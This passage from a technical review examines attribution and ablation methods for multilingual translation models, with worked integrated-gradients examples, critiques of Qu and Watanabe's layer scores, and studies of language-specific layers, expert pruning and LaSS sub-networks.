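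Fixing the earlier words can reduce the credit a layer gets for language choice. If a translation begins with "die vierte", the decoder is already likely to continue in German. The same two words are present at the reference input, so their effect is part of F(x′) and is not credited to any layer. The German layer could then get a low score for the third word even if the sentence is in German only because of that layer.

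The scores also depend on how the reference input treats the source sentence's language tag. If it sets the tag to zero along with the words, the scores reflect both the request for German and the content of the sentence. If it keeps the tag, as Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers, the scores mostly reflect the content.

### A worked example

Suppose that the next word must be German "die" or Dutch "de", and that only two layers affect the choice. With two candidates, the softmax reduces to

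P("die") = sigmoid(u + v), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

In this invented example, the shared layer contributes u = −2, which favours Dutch, and the language-specific layer contributes v = +3, which favours German. The sum is 1, so "die" has a probability of 0.731. If the reference is (0, 0), where neither layer contributes, the probability at the reference is 0.500, and integrated gradients divides the difference of 0.231 between the two layers.

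The layers' contributions are added together, so the gradient is the same for both. Its average along the line is 0.231, and each layer's score is this average times the distance the layer moves: −2 × 0.231 = −0.462 for the shared layer and 3 × 0.231 = 0.693 for the language-specific one. Removing either layer on its own gives different numbers:

| | Shared layer | Language-specific layer | Sum |
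|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −0.462 | +0.693 | +0.231 |
| Probability lost when the layer is removed | −0.222 | +0.612 | +0.390 |

Without the language-specific layer, the probability falls to 0.119. Without the shared layer, it rises by 0.222 to 0.953. Both rows are correct because ablation compares the full model with a model that lacks one layer, while attribution divides the difference between having both layers and having neither. Only the attribution scores have to add up to that difference.

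The rows differ only because the sigmoid is curved. Both methods give −2 and +3 if they divide u + v instead of the probability. Dhamdhere et al. and Shrikumar et al. scored the values before the softmax, whereas Sundararajan et al. used probabilities for their translation model. In a real decoder, using the values before the softmax wouldn't remove the gap completely, because the layers in between are non-linear too.

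The shared layer's negative score means that it pushes the output towards "de" rather than "die". For the Dutch word, both scores change sign, and the shared layer gets +0.462. A shared layer can therefore score negatively on a German word even if it represents the meaning well, because it pushes the output towards Dutch.

### How the reference changes the answer

The same two layers get very different scores from other starting points:

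| Reference (u, v) | Probability of "die" there | Shared layer | Language-specific layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | −0.462 | +0.693 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.119 | 0 | +0.612 |
| (0, 3) | 0.953 | −0.222 | 0 |
| (−2, 2) | 0.500 | 0 | +0.231 |
| (0, 2.5) | 0.924 | −0.257 | +0.064 |

From (−2, 0), the shared layer gets no credit because its contribution is −2 at both ends of the line, even though removing it would raise the probability by 0.222. This reference describes a model with its shared layer on and its language-specific layer off, like Qu and Watanabe's ablated model, so the language-specific layer's score of 0.612 equals its ablation effect. In the third row, only the shared layer is off in the reference, and its score equals its ablation effect. If both layers give zero on the reference input, Captum's direct version produces these two ablation effects when a researcher scores each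 layer separately, but −0.462 for the shared layer and +0.693 for the language-specific layer when the researcher scores them together.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference input that gives a near-zero or neutral output and conveys "a complete absence of signal". The fourth row shows why a neutral output isn't enough. The probability at (−2, 2) is 0.500, as it is at (0, 0), but the shared layer's score disappears and the language-specific layer's falls by two thirds. For text, they recommend vectors of zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, though they admit that zeros are not a valid input. The points along the line aren't valid sentences either, so integrated gradients, like ablation, relies on the model's behaviour on inputs absent from its training data.

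The last row is the most relevant to Qu and Watanabe's model. The requested language determines which language-specific layer runs, so the German layer still runs when the source words are all zeros. Suppose it contributes 2.5 towards German on that input, compared with 3 on the real sentence. Both conductance and Captum's direct version credit a layer only for the difference between its outputs on the two inputs, so the German layer's score drops to 0.064, although switching it off would still lower the probability by 0.612. If the layer selects German by adding nearly the same vector for every word, attribution could miss most of its effect.

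Ablation and attribution from (0, 0) have a different weakness, which is that they can score the same layer differently in two models that translate identically. On Triangle, where all three languages have their own layers, one could add a constant to the shared layer's output and subtract it from each language-specific term without changing any translation. But if the constant moved the example from (−2, 3) to (−1, 2), the language-specific layer's score from (0, 0) would fall from 0.693 to 0.462, and the effect of removing that layer would fall from 0.612 to 0.462. Training could produce either version. Conductance doesn't have this problem, because the constant is present for both the reference input and the actual input and cancels out. For the same reason, conductance can't credit a constant German signal to the layer that supplies it.

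## What has attribution found in translation models, and how reliable is it?

Qu and Watanabe present their layer attributions in a single figure, which plots scores for the words of example translations in three settings:

| Direction | Dataset | Status | Languages paired with the source in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian to Romanian | IWSLT17 | Zero-shot | English |
| English to Romanian | IWSLT17 | Supervised | Italian, Romanian, Dutch |
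| German to Dutch | Triangle | Zero-shot | Italian |

They score each of the two weight matrices in the shared feed-forward layer and each of the two in the language-specific one, and draw two conclusions. The shared layer always plays the main role in translation. The language-specific layer generally works against it on words that belong to one language, but the two contribute in a similar way to common words, especially punctuation. (In the text they use their name for both layers combined, but the labels in the figure show that they mean the language-specific one.)

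The pattern fits their theory of strict dependence. In the German-to-Dutch example, the shared layer should push towards Italian words, because training paired German sources only with Italian translations. The Dutch layer would then have to push against them to produce a Dutch word. A full stop is the same in Italian and Dutch, so both layers can push towards it.

### How much the figure supports

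The evidence for the first conclusion is weak because the figure compares the two kinds of feed-forward layer only with each other. It doesn't show how they rank against attention, which brings the source sentence into the decoder.

The comparison is also lopsided because the model multiplies the language-specific layer's output by t, which starts at 0.1, before adding it to the shared layer's output. Because the outputs are added, conductance uses the same gradients for both layers, as does Captum's direct version when a researcher scores them together. The layers' scores can therefore differ only because their outputs change differently between the reference input and the actual one. If their unscaled outputs are of similar size when training begins, the shared layer's scores will typically be about ten times as large at the start. Training changes t, but Qu and Watanabe show its learned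 values only for OPUS-100.

The shared layer's lead may come from the model's design rather than from where the model learned to represent meaning. The figure could still describe the finished model correctly, since a small layer may well contribute less.

Scores for both matrices of a feed-forward layer provide a check on the calculation, because everything that leaves the first matrix reaches the rest of the model through the second. With conductance, the two matrices should have the same total attribution at each position in the sentence. With Captum's direct version applied to one matrix at a time, only the sums over all positions have to match. If totals that should match clearly differ, the calculation used too few points or the plotted score isn't a plain sum. In the shared layer, the first matrix has 2,048 outputs and the second has 512, so averages would differ by a factor of four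 even if the totals agreed. Qu and Watanabe don't explain how they reduced hundreds of numbers to one score.

The second conclusion rests on signs, which the choice of reference input can reverse. In the invented example of German "die" and Dutch "de", the shared layer contributes −2 to the German word and the language-specific layer +3. Here are the scores from two different starting points:

| Contributions on the reference input (shared, language-specific) | Shared layer's score | Language-specific layer's score |
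|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.462 | +0.693 |
| (−3, 0) | +0.171 | +0.513 |

In the second row, the shared layer still favours Dutch on the real sentence, but its score for the German word is positive because it favours Dutch even more strongly on the reference input. The layers seem to work together, although their outputs on the real sentence haven't changed. This could easily happen in practice, since a decoder that gets no source words may fall back on the language it usually wrote in training. We can't tell what the opposite signs in the figure mean without knowing the reference input.

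The supervised example, English to Romanian, could have served as a control, but Qu and Watanabe describe the pattern for all three examples together. Training paired English with three languages, so an English source doesn't tie the shared layer to any one of them. If strict dependence causes the opposition, the opposition should therefore be weaker in this example than in the two zero-shot ones. If it is just as strong, it must have some other cause. The two layers run side by side and train together, so they could have learned to correct each other.

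They also give no rule for deciding which words belong to one language and no averages over a test set, so "generally" could mean 90% of words or 60%.

The best defence of the attribution results is their agreement with the ablation. Switching off the language-specific layers on Triangle made zero-shot translations revert to the supervised language, as one would expect if the two layers pushed towards different languages. Models trained without tags also produced the right language as long as they had language-specific layers. These experiments are good evidence that the language-specific layer pushes towards the requested language and that the rest of the Triangle model favours the supervised one. They provide no evidence for the claims about punctuation and the shared feed-forward layer's main role.

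The agreement may also come partly from how the score is defined. If Qu and Watanabe used Captum's direct version on one layer at a time, and the language-specific layer's output was close to zero on the reference input, the layer's score for a word would almost equal the effect of removing the layer.

### Following input tokens through M2M-100

Most attribution work on translation assigns credit to input tokens rather than layers. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) used a method they call ALTI+ to measure how much each output word depends on each source token and on the words the model has already written.

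Their method splits an attention layer's output vector y into a sum of vectors yⱼ, one for each token that the layer draws on, plus a constant. The residual connection counts towards the token it carries. Token j's contribution is

cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − yⱼ‖₁)

divided by the total for all tokens, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, if y = (4, 1) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 0), the two tokens get 5 − 1 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1, or 80 and 20 percent. To follow a token through the whole model, the method multiplies these shares along every route from the input to the decoder's last layer and adds up the routes.

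These shares are never negative, so they can't show when one token counteracts another. Ferrando and colleagues also leave out the decoder's feed-forward layers and the final softmax. They measure how much each token contributes to the decoder's last vector, which doesn't explain why the model produced "die" rather than "de". Qu and Watanabe scored the decoder's feed-forward layers but not the attention layers, which Ferrando and colleagues cover.

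In a six-layer German–English model, 41 percent of a token's final encoder vector came from that token itself and the rest from other tokens. In the 418-million-parameter version of M2M-100, the figure was above 47 percent, although its encoder is twice as deep. The two models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't establish whether M2M-100 keeps tokens more separate because its encoder has to serve many target languages.

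The language tags in M2M-100 contributed almost equally to every output word, except for names such as "Mr. Williams" and English loanwords such as "hobby", to which they contributed less. Ferrando and colleagues saw this in several language pairs and suggest that the model doesn't need the tag for words that occur in many languages. In their second conclusion, Qu and Watanabe similarly distinguish words that belong to one language from words that don't. The two studies used different models and methods, so their similar findings mildly support each other, although neither study reports how often its pattern holds.

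The source sentence's contribution also depended on the direction of translation. It was much lower when M2M-100 translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, for which it had little training data, than when it translated from those languages into English. French and Spanish showed no such gap. Ferrando and colleagues compare this to hallucination, in which a model writes fluent text unrelated to the source. When they induced hallucinations in the German–English model by inserting an unknown token into the partial translation, the source contribution also fell. The source contribution can therefore vary greatly with the output language, even when the weights are the same. The method doesn't identify which layers cause the difference.

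### How attention weights mislead

Ferrando and colleagues' method for calculating token contributions matched human word alignments more closely than attention weights did, although reading contributions off the attention weights would be much simpler. The comparison used 508 sentence pairs for which people had judged which German and English words correspond. For the German–English model, the method had an alignment error rate of 38.8 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for attention weights from the fifth decoder layer.

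Much of the difference comes from the end-of-sentence token, which got a large share of the attention but contributed almost nothing because its value vector is close to zero. The more attention the token received, the more information came through the residual connection from the words already written, so attending to it lets the model ignore the source.

The end-of-sentence token receives most of the cross-attention in NLLB-200, and Mutisya and Mugane call it an attention sink. This sink can make languages appear to share far more than they do. Suppose the model puts 83 percent of its attention on the end-of-sentence token for both Swahili and Somali, and the remaining 17 percent on one source word for Swahili and a different one for Somali. The attention vectors are (0.83, 0.17, 0) and (0.83, 0, 0.17), and their cosine similarity is 0.96, but it drops to zero when the sink is removed.

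Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing special tokens, language tags and punctuation, then rescaling the remaining attention weights to sum to one. After this correction, a score they call similarity rose from 36.7 to 70.7 percent. The name is misleading because the score measures how evenly a sentence's average attention is spread over the source tokens and doesn't compare languages. It will therefore nearly always rise when one dominant token is removed.

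The correction is sensible, but it also magnifies any noise in the remaining weights. For Kikuyu, content tokens had received 9.4 percent of the attention, so rescaling makes their weights more than ten times as large. The correction also doesn't show that those weights affect the translation.

Some of the corrected results are hard to accept. Mutisya and Mugane report an average entropy of 6.5 to 6.9 bits for the four African languages, but the maximum for sentences averaging 22.4 tokens is about 4.5 bits. They also describe attention as more diffuse when the model writes its own translation than when it follows a given one, although their score (53.8 compared with 70.7 percent) means that it is more concentrated. The sink is well supported, since it appears in all eight languages they tested. The differences they find between language families need to be recalculated before they can be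 relied on.

### Comparing attribution methods on translation

No one knows the correct attribution for a real translation, so researchers need an indirect test. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether the scores help another model. They took a trained translation model and used eight attribution methods to make maps of how strongly each source token influences each target token. They then trained small models from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs and built the maps into their attention. In the most successful setup, they multiplied the encoder's attention scores by the map. With maps from the multilingual model mBART, the small models reached these BLEU scores for translation into English:

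| Map | From German | From French | From Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Attention weights | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |

Value Zeroing, the best method here, is a small ablation. It sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' representations change. Raw attention did well only when Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the attention maps by multiplication. When they added, averaged or substituted the German–English maps instead, the scores fell below those of the model without a map. They attribute the drop to the last source token, which received very high attention in mBART, much like the sink in NLLB-200.

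Integrated gradients scores poorly, but the test is unusual. The maps depend on the reference translation, and the small model receives them at test time as well as in training, so they can leak information about the answer. Scores as high as 74 BLEU suggest that they do. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to rank the methods. They insert every map into an attention layer, so the ranking may still favour maps that resemble attention. They found that the maps a Transformer could reproduce most accurately were also the most useful.

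The maps also helped outside cross-attention, which was unexpected because they relate source tokens to target tokens, as cross-attention does. Inserting them into cross-attention rarely improved the translations and often made them worse. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the small model strays from the reference translation while the map stays fixed. Whatever the reason, a map can evidently be useful to another model without describing how the original model works.

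The test has limited relevance to Qu and Watanabe's analysis. It ranks input tokens, not decoder layers. It also reduces each token's gradient-based scores to the length of a vector, which is never negative, so we can't use it to check whether integrated gradients gets the signs right.

### Would an untrained model give the same picture?

If an attribution reflects what a model has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers by randomising the weights layer by layer from the output down. With integrated gradients, the bird in the input image was still visible in the attribution map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, however, the rank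 correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The bird stays visible when the weights are random because integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the reference input. Random weights scramble the gradient, but the input still contains the bird's outline. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a similar drop in rank correlation for an image classifier once its last layer is randomized.

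The layer scores in Qu and Watanabe's figure are also computed from a gradient and a distance. If the result for images carries over, the signs of the scores depend on training, but their sizes may not. This would weaken their first conclusion, because they judge a layer's contribution by the absolute value of its score, and the small initial value of t already gives the shared layer an advantage in an untrained model. Their second conclusion is less vulnerable to this problem.

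A weakness of the randomisation test is that its outcome depends on the data. Adebayo and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients, gave nearly the same maps for trained and random models. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) modified the test to use images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, and guided backpropagation passed. A translation test should likewise use sentences in which different layers ought to matter for different words.

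### What a score can't tell us

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear attribution methods, which include integrated gradients, may do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near the actual input. This result applies when all one can assume about the model is that it is a reasonably flexible neural network.

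For example, suppose that two models with a single input x both output 0 at the reference input x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1. Completeness requires a score of +1 in both cases. But the first model's output may rise steadily to 1, while the second's rises to 1.5 and is falling at x = 1. Increasing x slightly from 1 then raises the first output and lowers the second. The score adds up the changes along the whole path from the reference input, so it can't show whether a small increase at x = 1 would raise or lower the output.

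This also affects simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and certain choices of reference, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 in 25 to 50 percent of cases. They also trained neural networks on eight standard tabular and image datasets. Integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests, and an all-zero reference input generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum.

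The theorem limits what layer attribution can guarantee without further assumptions, though attribution may be more reliable for a particular translation model. We can't infer from a positive score alone that strengthening the German layer would make a German word more likely. In Qu and Watanabe's model, one could test this by raising t by a few percent and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated runs of this kind, which take a lot of computation when there are many inputs to vary but little for two layers.

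Comparing attribution methods is a less reliable check than it seems. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six methods on four datasets and finds that they often disagree and that users have no principled way to choose between them. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that this happens mainly because the methods measure effects differently, not because some are better. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), disagreement is informative only if the methods share choices such as the output score, the reference input and the path. Integrated gradients and attention weights share almost none of these, so we shouldn't expect them to agree in a translation model.

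### What would make a layer attribution credible

The most direct way to check attribution is to compare it with ablation word by word. A researcher would fix a translation, run the model with and without the language-specific layer, and record how the probability of each word changes. A Transformer can score all the words of a fixed translation at once, so this takes two runs per sentence. Integrated gradients with 50 points needs 50 gradient calculations per word, or 1,000 for a 20-word sentence. Ablation could therefore be run on the whole test set, and attribution on a random sample.

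A researcher comparing ablation with attribution should use the same earlier words, output score and replacement for the layer's output in both. Even then, the numbers won't match exactly if the researcher applies attribution to several layers together, but the signs should mostly agree. If they don't, the researcher can look for words on which the layers interact strongly.

The comparison also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which words belong to one language. One could count a token as common if it occurs regularly in the training text of every language, and as specific if it occurs in only one. Each of Qu and Watanabe's claims would then have a test that it could fail:

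| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The shared layer plays the main role | Score attention too, and repeat with an untrained model | Attention scores higher, or the shared layer leads by as much before training |
| The layers oppose each other on language-specific words | Use several reference inputs and word-by-word ablation | The signs change with the reference input or contradict the ablation |
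| Strict dependence causes the opposition | Compare Triangle with Square, where each source language has two partners | The opposition is equally strong in Square |

The last test is the most interesting because the plain model already translates well in Square's zero-shot directions. The shared layers there must have learned to follow the tag, so the language-specific layers should have much less to correct.

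## Which layers become language-specific when training or pruning decides?

Researchers apply ablation and attribution to a finished model, whose designers have already decided what the languages share. Qu and Watanabe put their language-specific layers in the decoder, so their experiments couldn't show what such layers would do in the encoder. Other researchers leave more of the decision to training. Some give the model both shared and language-specific weights and see which it relies on in each layer. Others start with shared weights and prune those that matter least for each language.

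### A choice at every encoder layer

In their work on language-specific encoder layers, Pires and colleagues used a model with 16 encoder layers and three decoder layers. It covers ten languages, with training data for all 90 directions, and in most experiments it has a separate decoder for each target language. During the search, encoder layer i computes

hᵢ = w₁ · shared(hᵢ₋₁) + w₂ · source(hᵢ₋₁) + w₃ · target(hᵢ₋₁)

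where hᵢ₋₁ is the output of the layer below. For Spanish to Korean, the vectors pass through a shared version of the layer, a Spanish version and a Korean version, and the output is a weighted average of the three results. Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and w₃, which are positive, add up to one and can differ from layer to layer. Each layer has only one Spanish version, which serves Spanish both as a source and as a target language.

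Averaged over three training runs, the source weight w₂ was highest near the bottom of the encoder and the target weight w₃ near the top. The shared weight w₁ stayed fairly constant and was the largest of the three in the middle. Because the three weights add up to one, the combined weight of the two language-specific versions also stayed about the same. From the bottom to the middle, w₁, w₂ and w₃ might go from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 (invented numbers). So the middle layers favour neither the source nor the target language, but these results aren't evidence that they use language-specific weights less.

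The mixed model has 804 million parameters and triples the encoder's computation. To get a practical model, Pires and colleagues kept only the version with the largest weight in each layer. Layers 3 and 4 became source-specific, by a small margin, and layers 13 to 15 became target-specific. The other 11 layers, including the bottom two and the top one, stayed shared. The researchers then trained this architecture from scratch, along with several alternatives.

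### Location and capacity

| Encoder | chrF | Parameters in total (millions) | Parameters used per direction (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 45.5 | 299 | 186 |
| Chosen by the search: source 3–4, target 13–15 | 46.4 | 441 | 186 |
| Source-specific layers 3–4 only | 46.1 | 356 | 186 |
| Target-specific layers 13–15 only | 45.8 | 385 | 186 |
| Swapped: target 3–4, source 13–15 | 45.2 | 441 | 186 |
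| Fully shared, model 1.5 times as wide | 46.5 | 509 | 296 |

The swapped model has as many parameters as the chosen one but scores 1.2 points lower, below even the fully shared encoder. Whether extra weights help therefore depends on where they are placed. The swap makes two changes at once, so it can't show whether the harm comes from treating source languages separately near the top, treating target languages separately near the bottom, or both.

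The exact layers matter much less than the general region. Moving the source-specific layers down by one, or the target-specific layers up by one, left the score at 46.4. Using the bottom two and top two layers gave 46.3.

The wider model reaches 46.5 without any language-specific encoder layers, so a fully shared encoder can perform well if it is large enough. It has 15 percent more parameters than the chosen model in total and uses 59 percent more for each direction. Language-specific layers thus add capacity with fewer parameters than widening the model does, but the comparison gives no evidence that languages need separate encoder weights. Pires and colleagues conclude that the wider model can't match theirs, but they compare it with a version that scored 46.8 after starting from the weights of the trained shared model. The wider model was not initialized this way.

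They trained each of these architectures only once. Their significance tests resample the test sentences, which doesn't measure variation from different random starting weights. For comparison, the supervised BLEU of Qu and Watanabe's plain model had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points over five runs. If chrF varies by a similar amount here, the effect of the swap is too large to be due to chance, but the 0.1-point difference between the chosen and the wider model could be.

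### When the decoder changes, so does the encoder

With one decoder for all languages, the search chose a different encoder, in which layer 4 was source-specific and layers 12 to 16 were target-specific. This model scored 46.3 chrF, compared with 44.7 for a fully shared model and 45.8 for a fully shared model 1.5 times as wide. Pires and colleagues suggest that the extra target-specific layers make up for the missing separate decoders. When they extended the search to the decoder in preliminary experiments, every decoder layer became target-specific. How much of the encoder becomes target-specific therefore depends partly on the decoder.

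Target-specific layers can also make zero-shot translation worse. In another experiment, the training data paired each language only with English and with languages of its own group. Swahili was alone in its group, so its only partner was English. Translation from European languages other than English into Swahili scored 11.7 chrF with the language-specific layers and 34.2 without them. In the opposite direction, the language-specific layers raised the score from 23.5 to 46.4.

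The five Swahili layers at the top of the encoder had only processed English sentences being translated into Swahili, and Pires and colleagues suspect that they overfitted to English. Qu and Watanabe added language-specific layers to make a language less dependent on its only training partner, but in Pires and colleagues' model such layers seem to have increased that dependence, possibly because they replace a shared layer, whereas Qu and Watanabe's small layers run beside one.

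In *Share or Not?*, Zhang, Bapna and colleagues route each token separately instead of making one choice per layer. A gate uses the token's vector to send the token down either a shared or a language-specific path. The gate's output is always 0 or 1, so there is no mixture to convert into a choice afterwards. A budget limits how much language-specific capacity the model can use, and training determines how that capacity is spread over the sub-layers. In principle, such a model could process a number with shared weights and an inflected verb in the same sentence with language-specific ones, a split that a search over whole layers can't find.

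### Which languages benefit from their own weights?

For M2M-100, Fan and colleagues placed the language-specific layers by hand. They divided 100 languages into 46 groups, giving each of the 28 languages with the most data its own group and grouping the rest mostly by shared vocabulary. In a preliminary test on ten languages, models of two sizes scored 17.3 and 17.8 BLEU with language-specific layers in the decoder, and 17.1 and 17.5 with them in the encoder. The researchers considered the difference insignificant and continued with the decoder.

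Their comparison with larger shared models shows who gains:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Little data: BLEU | Medium: BLEU | Much data: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 1.2 | 10.1 | 23.4 | 37.5 |
| Fully shared | 12 | 11.8 | 24.2 | 39.9 |
| 6 of 24 decoder layers specific to a language group | 10 | 10.5 | 24.7 | 40.3 |

Directions with much data did best with separate weights, while directions with little data gained far more from a large shared model. Fan and colleagues also sent a fifth of the training sentences through the layer of a randomly chosen language group. This raised BLEU by about 0.8 points for languages with little or medium data and left the others unchanged. Apparently, the smaller groups' layers had seen too few sentences, and extra ones helped even though they were in other groups' languages.

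In a further experiment, they froze a trained model with 12 billion parameters and trained only a new language-specific decoder layer for five languages. BLEU rose by 0.9 points on average. The gain must come from the new layer, since the shared weights couldn't change. The source of the gain was less certain when Qu and Watanabe added German to their models.

### How much of the encoder should languages share?

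Boggia, Grönroos and colleagues (2023), in *Dozens of Translation Directions or Millions of Shared Parameters?*, varied the amount of sharing directly. They trained models with six encoder layers, sharing the top zero to six and making the rest specific to the source language. Every target language had its own decoder. Zero-shot BLEU rose steadily as the number of shared layers went from zero to four. With 36 languages besides English, it fell only when all six were shared.

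They also tested the encoder's vectors outside translation. They trained a classifier on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then applied it to other languages. Sharing more layers generally narrowed the gap between English and the other languages, so the vectors had become less dependent on the language. But on tests of understanding within a single language, accuracy tended to fall when many layers were shared, especially for languages other than English. Sharing by representation can therefore increase without the vectors capturing meaning any better, and the best number of shared layers depends on the test.

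A single shared layer may not be enough. Mickus, Vázquez and Attieh (2024), in *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You*, compared six architectures on six languages and trained each three times. When all training pairs involved English, four of them scored as follows on United Nations documents:

| Encoder | Decoder | Supervised BLEU | Zero-shot BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 34.5 | 11.7 |
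| Separate, with one shared top layer | Separate | 34.0 | 11.9 |
| Shared | Separate | 35.9 | 17.9 |
| Shared | Shared | 33.1 | 17.6 |

Earlier researchers had argued that a shared layer on top of separate encoders would produce a common representation and so improve zero-shot translation. Here the shared layer made almost no difference, while sharing the whole encoder added about six points. The fully shared encoder may have just been better trained, however, because all the models saw the same number of training examples, and it learned from every language while each separate encoder learned from only some of the data. Mickus and colleagues also hesitate to attribute the gain to generalisation rather than to better overall performance.

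### Pruning NLLB-200 for one language at a time

Training can also produce a division of labour that nobody designed, as the log of the gate's choices in NLLB-200 suggested. Koishekenov and colleagues tested whether languages depend on different feed-forward experts by removing about 80 percent of them, keeping those that the gate most often ranked first and weighted most heavily. They kept 216 experts in the encoder and 72 in the decoder, out of 768 each, and tested the model on 53 languages:

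| Experts kept | chrF++ |
|---|---|
| All | 36.81 |
| Chosen for each language pair | 36.59 |
| Encoder experts chosen for the source language, decoder experts for the target language | 36.61 |
| The same for all languages | 35.34 |
| None (3.3-billion-parameter model with ordinary layers instead) | 35.81 |

Keeping the same experts for all languages lowers the score by 1.5 points, while choosing them by language lowers it by 0.2, so languages rely on different experts to some extent. Choosing experts for each language pair brings no further benefit, which suggests that the experts that matter for translating into Korean are much the same whatever the source language. Many experts matter little to any language, since Koishekenov and colleagues could remove the same half for every pair without loss.

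The scores slightly understate the damage from pruning. The pruned model occasionally translated a sentence correctly and then repeated or paraphrased the translation, which chrF++ penalises less than spBLEU.

The overlap between the chosen experts shows where the languages differ. Koishekenov and colleagues selected the most important quarter of the experts for pairs of five languages, then divided the number of experts that two selections share by the number that appear in either. Two random quarters would on average share 1/16 of all experts and together contain 7/16, so the overlap expected by chance is about 14 percent.

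| Selections compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Decoder, same target language | 55–87% |
| Decoder, different target languages | 13–39% |
| Encoder, different source languages | 33–48% |

The decoder experts chosen for different target languages sometimes overlap no more than chance would predict. The highest overlap, 39 percent, is between the related languages French and Asturian. The encoder experts chosen for different source languages always overlap well above chance. For a given source language, the encoder experts are identical whatever the target, as they must be because the encoder receives no target tag. These results come from a single model, which Koishekenov and colleagues acknowledge as a risk. Translating into French with the decoder experts chosen for Korean would be a sharper test of whether those experts are language-specific.

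### Sub-networks of individual weights

Most translation models have no experts to remove, but researchers can prune individual weights. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language Specific Sub-network for Multilingual Machine Translation*, developed a method called LaSS, which has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary multilingual model.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it on each language pair.
3. In each copy, mark the weights with the largest absolute values. The list of marked weights is the pair's mask.
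4. Return to the original model and train it on all pairs, with each pair using and updating only the weights in its mask.

The masks left out 70 percent of the weights for a small dataset and 30 percent for a large one. On the large dataset, LaSS improved BLEU by an average of 1.2 points over 36 translation directions, while random masks lowered it by 2.4 points.

In both the encoder and the decoder, the masks for different languages differed more in the top and bottom layers than in the middle. This roughly agrees with the results of the search by Pires and colleagues. The feed-forward layers were an exception, with masks that differed most in the middle of the encoder and at the top of the decoder.

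He, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Gradual Pruning for Language-Specific Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, changed how the masks arise. They remove weights gradually during fine-tuning and score each one by

S = −Σₜ (∂Loss/∂W)ₜ · Wₜ

A training step moves a weight in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the score rises when training pushes the weight away from zero and falls when training pushes it towards zero. On eight languages paired with English, this method scored 2.06 BLEU higher than the ordinary model.

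When He and colleagues applied the method only to attention, the gain was 1.22 points, compared with 0.49 for feed-forward layers. They infer that attention is more language-specific. Pires and colleagues found the opposite in their encoder layers. Compared with the shared encoder, making only the feed-forward part language-specific raised chrF by 0.8 points, and making only the attention language-specific raised it by 0.4. But the first change added 95 million parameters and the second 48 million, so the gain per added parameter was about the same. He and colleagues added no parameters, so their result is better evidence about which parts work worse when languages share them.

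### What the masks do in translation

For zero-shot directions, Lin and colleagues combined existing masks. French to Chinese used the encoder part of the French–English mask and the decoder part of the English–Chinese one, which raised BLEU from 5.5 to 32.0. (Their language identification program recognised only 31.3 percent of this output as Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with so high a score.) They then swapped in parts of other languages' masks:

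| Encoder mask | Decoder mask | French to Chinese, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| French | Chinese | 32.0 |
| Spanish | Chinese | 30.9 |
| Czech | Chinese | 30.5 |
| French | Spanish | 7.1 |

Swapping masks between languages is a better control than using random masks. A random mask discards many large weights that every language needs, so it would do harm even if no weight were language-specific. A Spanish mask also keeps large weights, but those weights were chosen for Spanish. The encoder masks are nearly interchangeable by this test, but the decoder masks are not.

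The last row is similar to asking Qu and Watanabe's model for German but running its Dutch layer. Lin and colleagues report only BLEU for that row, so the output may have been good Spanish, bad Chinese or something else.

### Do the masks describe the original model?

Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, object that masks like these may be a product of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Spanish changes the weights, so the mask describes a model adapted to Spanish. The original multilingual model may have had no such division. They add that, in earlier work, different random seeds for fine-tuning led to different sub-networks and unstable results. (They look instead at which neurons fire in the unmodified model.)

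The objection doesn't affect the improvement in translation, since step 4 trains the model to use whatever masks it gets. But other groups have measured smaller improvements. On the same eight languages, Lin and colleagues report an average gain of 1.6 BLEU for LaSS, while He and colleagues measured 0.5. Tan and colleagues, who used a different test set, found a gain of 1.2 for translation into English and a loss of 0.2 for translation out of it, which also averages to a gain of 0.5.

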